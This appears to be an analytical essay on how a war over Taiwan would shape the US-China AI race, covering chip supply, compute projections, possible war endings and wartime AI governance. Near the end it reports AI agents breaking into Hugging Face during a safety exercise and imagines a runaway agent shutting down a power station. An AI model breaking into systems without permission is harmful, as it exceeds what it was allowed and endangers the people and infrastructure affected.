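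Huawei's early production relied partly on foreign-made chips. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for Huawei, which got them through intermediaries despite American export controls. Huawei also bought large stocks of Korean memory before the United States restricted sales in late 2024. Its early production therefore overstates what China can make alone.

Memory may be a tighter limit than processors. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading maker of the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, could produce about two million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, less than half the number Huawei plans to make. CXMT is new to this kind of memory and could improve quickly, and China has strong reasons to spend heavily on it.

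More than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 went to China, but those sales did not include extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which China is trying to build for itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

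Under Made in China 2025, a programme from 2015, Chinese companies were supposed to make 40 per cent of the chips China used by 2020, but Defense Priorities reports that they made 5.9 per cent. Lawfare says the more recent expansion has had mixed success. China can, however, make up for weaker chips by spending more. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a leading model on older chips might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much as on the latest ones. That would ruin a private company, but a government that thought AI decisive might pay it for a few projects.

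### Installed compute

The best public comparison of installed compute comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In a 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the machines' total computing power and China about 15 per cent. They estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. China may have more than the study found, because its companies have reason to hide smuggled chips. Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries, but they would probably lose access to it in a war.

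In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, and that the total was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, 70 per cent of all AI compute is less than a year old. How much compute each country had when a war began would depend heavily on the date, because a year's deliveries could triple its stock.

### Why recovery estimates run from 20 months to 15 years

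*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives the shortest estimate, which is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The post links to a report for this figure but doesn't give the assumptions behind it. Twenty months could make sense as an estimate of how far rivals' technology lags, because Intel and Samsung already have advanced fabs, but it seems much too short for them to replace TSMC's volume.

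Twenty months is also about how long it takes to build a large fab in Taiwan, compared with around 38 months in the United States, according to an executive cited by TechSpot whose company builds them. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* gives an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to production for some 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020, though many were simpler than today's. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs*, the source of that average, partly blames slow American building on permit rules, which a wartime government could suspend.

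Once its building is finished, a fab still needs equipment before it can make chips. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* estimates that one advanced plant takes three to five years and costs over $20 billion, assuming that workers, materials and equipment are all available, which they might not be after a war. ASML sold 44 extreme ultraviolet machines in 2024 and had sold roughly 300 by the end of 2025. If half of those were in Taiwan and the war destroyed them, ASML would need more than three years to replace them at its 2024 rate, even if nobody else bought any.

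Longer estimates also account for the loss of Taiwan's engineers. In the ChinaTalk interview, Breckenfeld says a few years is an optimistic estimate for new fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea, and that they might have poor yields even then. He thinks the industry would be "a decade behind, at least" without those engineers.

The 15-year estimate comes from the introduction to the same interview, which assumes that war or an embargo destroys Taiwan's entire chip industry. According to the introduction, replacing it would cost trillions of dollars, and world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years while companies rebuilt fabs, tools and know-how. This seems too pessimistic, because if Taiwan makes a fifth of the world's chips, most of the industry would remain. Production could fall that far only if fabs elsewhere also stopped, for instance because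 they depended on Taiwanese materials. The interview also predates TSMC's production in Arizona.

Most of the range therefore comes from different assumptions about what the war destroys and what counts as recovery. If the plants survived a blockade, production could largely recover within a year or so of its end. If the plants were destroyed but many engineers escaped, the United States and its allies might regain the pre-war volume of AI chips in four to seven years. That guess accounts for the time needed to deliver new machines and assumes that AI chips get priority at every advanced fab. If the engineers were also lost, or South Korea's plants were also destroyed, a ten-year recovery would not be surprising.

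### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how installed compute and new production combine. Suppose that a fifth of all chips fail or wear out each year:

next year's stock = 0.8 × this year's stock + new chips

In this example, the United States starts with 100 units of compute and China with 20, the ratio Epoch AI found. In the first year of the war, the United States adds 15 units and China adds 8. These additions and the growth rates are invented. American production then grows by 50 per cent a year as packaging and memory plants open. The table shows the stock at the end of each year, including a case in which American production stays at 15 units for three years before growing.

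| Year | United States | United States, growth delayed | China, output up 50% a year | China, output doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 99 | 91 | 31 | 35 |
| 3 | 113 | 88 | 43 | 60 |
| 4 | 141 | 93 | 61 | 112 |
| 5 | 188 | 108 | 90 | 218 |

If both countries' output grows by 50 per cent a year, the United States still has about twice as much compute as China after five years. If China's output doubles every year instead, China has 218 units by year five and the United States has 188. To match the United States in year five, China would need growth of about 91 per cent a year. When American growth is delayed, China overtakes the United States in year four if its output doubles every year, and in year seven if it grows by 50 per cent a year.

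The American head start matters less each year. Because a fifth of the chips stop running each year, only 33 of the original 100 units are still running after five years (0.8^5 = 0.33). If attacks or power cuts destroyed half of the American stock on the first day, the United States would have 55 units instead of 95 after one year, but 172 instead of 188 after five.

China would find it very hard to keep doubling its output every year, because it would have to make 16 times as many chips in year five as in year one. Raising yields from 40 to 80 per cent would double output, but the remaining eightfold increase would have to come from more machines, faster machines or better designs, probably under an embargo. Growth of 50 per cent a year would require only a fivefold increase, and better yields could provide a large part of that. The United States would also need a fivefold increase to grow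 at that rate, but it could get much of it by packaging processors that Arizona can already make. On present evidence, the United States looks more likely than China to have the faster growth, unless the war also shuts down South Korea's memory plants.

Better data could replace each of the invented numbers. The starting stocks should be counts of working chips in each country on the day the war began, adjusted for quality. First-year production should be the smallest of the processor, packaging and memory figures, and include chips already in warehouses. Growth rates should come from machine deliveries, yields and plant schedules. Owners would probably keep old chips running if they couldn't buy new ones, which would lower the loss rate. If only a tenth of chips were lost each year, a China that doubled its output would lead by only 240 units to 234 in year five.

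### Electricity and better algorithms

Chips need electricity, and China generated more than twice as much as the United States in 2024. It also added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, compared with about 50 in the United States. Much of the new Chinese capacity was solar, which on average produces well below its maximum. Plentiful power lets China run large numbers of inefficient chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, uses about four times as much electricity as the Nvidia system it competes with.

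Electricity would probably not limit the United States in the first years of a chip shortage, because companies would have prepared power for chips that never arrived. It could become a limit again once chip production recovered. China mines most of its own coal, so a naval blockade would threaten its electricity supply less than its oil supply.

Better algorithms would make every chip more useful. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If both countries improved at that rate, the gap between them would not change. But a small lead in algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips. In the case where China has 218 units and the United States 188, American developers would need a lead of about two months to make up the difference. A six-month lead would make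 their 188 units equivalent to about 316.

China could gain in the same way if it stole American methods or discovered better ones. But a country short of chips can't rely on better algorithms to make up for the shortage. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, and Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past improvement in algorithms came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones.

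## How the war might end, and the AI race after it

The United States would probably lead in AI after a failed Chinese invasion. China's best chance of leading would come from a surrender or settlement that left Taiwan's chip plants running and gave Beijing a large share of their output. A long war or the use of nuclear weapons would make the leader much harder to predict. Nobody has modelled AI development after each of these endings, so forecasts have to draw on studies of sanctions, alliances and chip supply. Those forecasts get less reliable the further they reach into the 2030s.

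### China takes Taiwan

China could win by defeating American forces, or because the United States stayed out. A war between China and the United States would probably leave Taiwan's chip plants in ruins. The plants might survive if the United States stayed out, especially if Taipei gave in before any landing.

In *Taiwan: The Stakes*, Collins, Erickson and Pottinger (2024) argue that few other disasters of the coming decade would compare with China taking the island by force or threats. Much of their case is about allies' trust in the United States. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and rely on extended deterrence, the American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If the United States failed to save Taiwan, both might doubt that promise and build nuclear weapons of their own.

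Japan could probably build nuclear weapons first, because it can separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Collins and his co-authors put its domestic stock at about nine tons, enough by their figures for more than 2,000 modern warheads. Japan is further from an arsenal than that suggests, because plutonium from power reactors is harder to make into reliable weapons, and Japan would still have to design a warhead and fit it to a missile. They think South Korea, which has 26 reactors but no plants to produce weapons material, would need "a handful of years". China might then build more warheads, India might respond to China, and Pakistan to India. Iran and Saudi Arabia could follow. Collins and his co-authors estimate that the whole chain could add hundreds of warheads to the world's stockpiles.

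Nuclear proliferation would probably affect AI mainly through the chip trade. Washington has discouraged its allies from building nuclear weapons by offering them protection and threatening to cut them off from American technology and trade. It could hardly carry out that threat against South Korea, which makes most of the memory in AI accelerators, or against Japan, which supplies many chipmaking materials. A nuclear-armed ally would also depend less on American protection and so have less reason to enforce American export controls on China.

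Other scholars expect a smaller loss. Daryl Press found in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in past crises judged an enemy's threats by its current power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. If allies think the same way, Japan would mostly consider whether the United States still had strong forces and good reasons to defend it. Japan, unlike Taiwan, also has a defence treaty with the United States. Jennifer Kavanagh and Stephen Wertheim argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that Washington could keep its position in Asia without Taiwan if it first helped its allies strengthen their defences.

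Analysts also disagree about the military value of Taiwan's location. Collins, Erickson and Pottinger say that Japan's defence depends on friendly control of the whole island chain, and they quote a Chinese air force textbook on blockading Japan once Taiwan is in Chinese hands. Brendan Green and Caitlin Talmadge concluded in 2022 that Taiwan would be a valuable base for Chinese submarines and underwater listening equipment. Jonathan Caverley of the US Naval War College replied in 2025 that control of the island would change the military balance much less than they suggest.

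American alliances survived the fall of Saigon in 1975, as Collins and his co-authors acknowledge. They think this was because the United States was then far ahead of its rivals in wealth, technology and military power, which would not be true after a defeat by China. This is a fair point, but by the same reasoning, losing a large part of the American fleet would probably do more harm than losing Taiwan. Staying out would do less damage to the alliances than fighting and losing if Press is right, but more if allies mainly care about resolve. South Korea and Japan would probably move closer to nuclear weapons in either case, but they could stop short of building them. Shinzo Abe, a former Japanese prime minister, suggested in 2022 that Japan discuss hosting American nuclear weapons.

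A Chinese victory that destroyed the chip plants would do little for Chinese AI directly. Many of Taiwan's engineers would try to leave, and the United States and Japan would compete to hire them. Winning would strengthen the Communist Party at home, but it wouldn't necessarily free money for AI, because China would have to occupy Taiwan and could turn its forces towards the wider Pacific. Collins and his co-authors warn that the world would have to settle for older chips, of which China is becoming the largest producer. Their warning was more convincing in 2024, before TSMC's Arizona plant was producing in volume. The United States would probably still lead in the early 2030s if Japan and South Korea kept supplying it. Its position later in the decade is much less certain, because Beijing would have more power over whom its neighbours traded with.

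### A takeover of TSMC without an invasion

China would gain far more if it won control of TSMC without a battle. In *Annexation of Taiwan*, Collins and Erickson (2024) think Beijing is considerably more likely to start with coercion than with a D-Day-style landing, and they describe how coercion might win it the chip industry.

China would begin by stopping or inspecting sea and air traffic to Taiwan, a quarantine it could tighten or relax. Shipping companies and their insurers would stay away. An American president would find it harder to order an attack on ships enforcing a quarantine than to help fight off an invasion. Beijing would then offer to lift the quarantine if Chinese state-controlled companies got control of TSMC. Taiwan would remain nominally sovereign, and TSMC's plants and staff would be unharmed.

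Collins and Erickson compare this to Nazi Germany's takeover of the Škoda arms works in Czechoslovakia just before the Second World War, but expect the consequences to be far worse. To show how valuable skilled people are, they cite the more than 1,600 German rocket specialists the United States brought over after the war. The US Army estimated that these specialists advanced its rocket programmes by ten years.

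TSMC can't run without foreign machines, chemicals and software, so the United States and its allies could shut it down by refusing to supply it. Collins and Erickson argue that they might not dare, because their own companies would lose their chips too. Beijing could also divide the allies by selling to most foreign customers as before. It might reserve the best chips for Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, stop TSMC from investing in Arizona, and demand foreign chip designs in return for supplies, in which case American export controls would collapse.

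For this to work, Taipei and Washington would both have to give in, the foreign suppliers would have to keep delivering, and enough engineers would have to stay. The German specialists came from a ruined country, but TSMC's engineers could easily find well-paid work in Arizona or Japan. Any one of these conditions might hold, but it seems unlikely that all of them would.

The danger should also shrink over time. In 2028, an embargo on a Chinese-controlled TSMC would cut American AI companies off from most of their chips, so a threat to impose one would be hard to believe. By 2035, an embargo might be painful but tolerable if the plants planned for the United States, Japan and South Korea had opened. If the takeover succeeded in the next few years, China would probably lead in AI by the mid-2030s. This is the clearest route to a Chinese lead, because China would take the world's best chip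 production from its rivals.

### The invasion fails

The German Marshall Fund's *A Failed Chinese Invasion of Taiwan Would Be Disastrous for Xi Jinping* points out that most wargames concentrate on the first days or weeks of a war and seldom examine what happens if China loses. In the fund's longer study, by Glaser and colleagues, Chinese troops withdraw after several months but China keeps Kinmen and Matsu. Zack Cooper's chapter on diplomacy estimates how likely other governments would be to take various steps against China after that defeat, and after a minor conflict lasting a few weeks.

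| Step | After a minor conflict | After a failed invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Ban technology cooperation | medium | high |
| Sanction Chinese companies | medium | high |
| Freeze Chinese leaders' assets | very low | high |
| Ban travel by Chinese elites, including students | very low | medium |
| Form an Asian alliance like NATO | very low | low |
| Sign a defence treaty with Taiwan | very low | low |

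These are one expert's judgements, but the pattern is plausible. Technology restrictions are likely even after a small conflict, partly because governments have already prepared many of them. Governments are unlikely to form new alliances, even after a large war, because doing so would commit them to fighting the next one. Cooper expects the United States to act first, followed by the other G7 countries and then other rich democracies. But more than 50 countries supported China over Hong Kong, so it would keep many of its markets and have many places through which to smuggle chips.

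Defeat could end Xi's rule even if the Party survived, and a new leader might offer concessions to get sanctions lifted. The new leader could also blame the defeat on weak technology and spend more on AI than Xi did. A succession struggle might delay large projects for a year or two, but the rival factions would have little reason to abandon them.

Money would be a longer-lasting problem. A failed invasion would drive away many of the foreign customers that China's growth now depends on. Logan Wright and Charlie Vest note in the same study that Chinese government revenue had already been flat for six years. Beijing could still put AI first, but it would also need to replace a fleet and support its banks.

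China would lose skilled people too. Its 2020 census counted about 158,000 residents from Taiwan, many of them technical staff in factories, and Wright and Vest expect such people to leave even in a minor conflict. An American travel ban or wartime suspicion could likewise push some Chinese-educated AI researchers to leave the United States for China. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States.

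If the invasion failed, the United States would probably lead the AI race into the mid-2030s. It would have the larger stock of chips, allied suppliers and a friendly Taiwan with engineers who wanted to rebuild. This prediction is firmer than those for the other endings, but it depends on American data centres and South Korean memory plants surviving the war mostly intact.

### A long war without a decision

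The war might also go on for years, with Chinese troops holding part of the island or the two navies fighting over a blockade. Wuthnow warns in *China's Use of Force on Taiwan* that an invasion could turn into a quagmire like Russia's war in Ukraine. This would threaten the security of both China and the Communist Party, and strain the party's relations with the army. American presidential elections in 2028 and 2032 would give voters two chances to elect a president who promised to end the war, and Beijing might hold out in the hope that they would.

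A long war would give Wright and Vest's three trade blocs (one American, one Chinese and one trying to deal with both) time to harden, but also time for trade to leak between them. A tabletop exercise held in Berlin in December 2025 shows how this could happen. In the scenario, described in Jerzewski's *Navigating a Two-Theater Contingency* (2026), China quarantined Taiwan while Russia put pressure on Europe. China cut off exports of critical raw materials to European arms makers, then offered access to its market to European states that stayed neutral. The European players talked a lot about unity but hesitated to use the EU's economic weapons against China, because their industries depended on it. South Korea hedged, while Japan did more than the others to prepare for the fighting.

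One exercise can't predict how governments would behave, but two of the countries that hesitated in it matter a great deal for AI. South Korea has memory plants, and the Netherlands, which preferred diplomacy and legal arguments, has ASML. Without either country changing sides, China would gain a lot if the Dutch kept servicing machines already in Chinese plants, or if Korean memory reached China through a neutral port.

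A long war would also shrink the American lead in chips. Both governments would probably take over much of AI funding from private investors. China could do this faster through its state banks, while the United States could borrow more cheaply, at least at first. Taiwan's engineers would have years to leave, and most would probably go to the United States or Japan.

The United States would probably lead the AI race for the first three or four years of a long war. After that, predicting the leader would be close to guessing, and the best evidence would come from wartime developments, such as whether South Korean plants were still running and whether Chinese factories were still expanding under the embargo.

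### A settlement

Washington might bargain away chips or chip technology in a settlement, as the LessWrong post on war timelines warns. That could shift the AI race towards China even if China had won nothing on the battlefield. The Trump administration has already loosened controls on chip sales while negotiating with China about other things.

Wright and Vest, by contrast, think that after a minor conflict, controls on chip exports to China would probably persist or expand, and that companies would move some of their suppliers out of both China and Taiwan. The outcome would depend largely on which side was under more pressure during the talks. If a blockade had stopped American data centre construction and shaken the stock market, Washington would badly want chip shipments to resume. If American convoys had already broken the blockade, it would have little reason to make concessions to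 end the conflict.

Selling finished chips as a concession would help Chinese developers at once, but Washington could stop the sales later. Selling advanced lithography machines would take years to have much effect, but nobody could take the machines back. American negotiators worried about the next election might prefer to sell the machines because the harm would come later, although it could easily be greater.

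China might instead demand a guaranteed share of Taiwan's output. This could count for more in the long run than either side's stock of chips at the time of the ceasefire. If a fixed fraction of chips fails each year and production is steady, a country's working stock eventually settles at

stock = yearly supply / fraction lost each year

The starting stock drops out of the formula, so the ratio between two countries' stocks approaches the ratio between their yearly supplies. The table shows a hypothetical case in which Taiwan makes 60 units of compute a year, the United States makes 15 and China makes 8, and the United States gets all of Taiwan's output that China does not.

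| China's share of Taiwan's output | American supply | Chinese supply | American lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75 | 8 | 9.4 to 1 |
| a quarter | 60 | 23 | 2.6 to 1 |
| a half | 45 | 38 | 1.2 to 1 |

China would draw level if it received about 56 per cent. If a fifth of all chips failed each year, the two stocks would move about two thirds of the way to their final levels within five years. Actual production would keep growing, so these ratios are only a guide, but they show how a clause about chips could undo most of a large lead.

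A settlement that restored the pre-war position would leave the United States ahead in AI, because Taiwan's chip plants would restart and American companies would again be their best customers. It would also leave both governments in place and most engineers at home. A settlement generous to China could bring it close to equality with the United States by the mid-2030s, and might be hard to recognise as a defeat when signed.

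### A ceasefire or collapse after nuclear use

Most American and Chinese data centres could survive a war in which nuclear weapons exploded only at sea or on Taiwan. The United States would probably still lead the AI race, for the same reasons as after a conventional war, but this is much less certain. Taiwan's chip industry might take a decade to recover, if its engineers were ever willing to return.

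Much of the aftermath would depend on who had used nuclear weapons first and what they had gained. If China had fired first, neutral governments would find it harder to justify trading with it as usual, though fear might keep some of them quiet. If it had also kept part of Taiwan, as it did in several of the CSIS–MIT games, other countries would have seen that nuclear weapons can rescue a failing war. Japan and South Korea would then face far more pressure to build their own than after a conventional defeat. Both superpowers would spend heavily on warheads, missile defence and shelters. AI for early warning and tracking enemy launchers would probably get more money, and commercial AI much less.

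An electromagnetic pulse could put China ahead in the AI race if it left American data centres without power for months while Chinese ones kept running. Researchers would probably move to wherever there was electricity, possibly Canada or Europe.

After a general nuclear war, neither country would be likely to lead in AI in the 2030s. The knowledge behind AI would survive, because copies of research papers and many trained models exist all over the world. A country with electricity and imported accelerators, such as one of the Gulf states, could keep running these models and improve them slightly. It could not easily train much larger ones, because no surviving country would have all the machines, materials and skills needed to make advanced chips. Leading in AI might then mean keeping old hardware running for as long as possible. There is almost no research on AI development after a nuclear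 war, so this is speculation.

### AI under wartime governments

War would also change who controlled AI and how carefully they built it. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its orders ahead of those of a company's other customers, so it could direct scarce chips to a single project without taking over any AI company. China's government could act more directly by merging the country's leading AI developers. Both governments would probably keep the work secret. According to the LessWrong post, this secrecy would probably leave little room for safety research.

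Testing a model takes time and computing power, both of which would be scarce. Secrecy would keep out independent researchers, who might find faults the developers had missed. Officials who believed the enemy was a few months behind would not welcome a report that their best system was unsafe. If the war had left the two sides level in compute, both might be afraid to slow down. A reader's comment under the post adds that one side might then build an AI that does what its makers intend but is weaker than a rival system that does not.

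State control could help in some ways. Armed forces want systems that follow orders, and they guard their secrets better than most companies, so stealing a model would be harder. A single national project could also pause without losing ground to a domestic competitor. These advantages would probably not make up for the loss of time and outside scrutiny, because the project would still have a foreign rival.

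Attacks on data centres would make AI harder to oversee. American missiles could reach data centres near the Chinese coast. Most American data centres are out of range of China's conventional missiles, so sabotage and cyberattacks are the more likely threats to them. Each government would respond by spreading its chips over more sites, with some underground and others on military bases. That would protect the chips but make them much harder for foreign inspectors to count if the two countries later wanted to limit AI.

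### Whether the AI talks would survive

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aims included preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways of testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

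The talks would almost certainly stop if war broke out. China has suspended dialogues over much less. In 2022 it cancelled several military meetings and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in 2024 it halted arms-control talks over American arms sales to the island. The AI agreement is part of an eight-point consensus that includes tariffs and a trade council, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* explains, so a collapse in trade relations could end it too.

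The incident channel has a better chance of surviving. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that it could stay useful when tension is high, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. He thinks one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country without permission. This has already happened in the United States, where nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If a runaway American agent shut down a Chinese power station during a war, Beijing would take it for an attack. The channel would be most valuable then, but an American warning would reveal a weakness to Beijing, which might not believe the warning.

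Some people hope that a war would shock the two governments into an agreement, or at least slow AI down through lost chips and mutual sabotage. A chip shortage could make a limit on AI easier to agree on, because neither country could grow quickly anyway and inspectors would have only a few working chip plants to watch. A frightening accident with a military AI might also persuade leaders who had ignored warnings in peacetime.

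But the shortage would end, and each government would know that the first to rebuild could take the lead. Both would have spent the war hiding their chips and learning to distrust everything the other said. McGuire and Ottinger's assumption that an invasion would make cooperation on AI less likely therefore seems right for most endings. Cooperation would be most likely after a ceasefire that left both governments secure and neither clearly ahead, particularly if their officials had already met and agreed on what counts as an incident.
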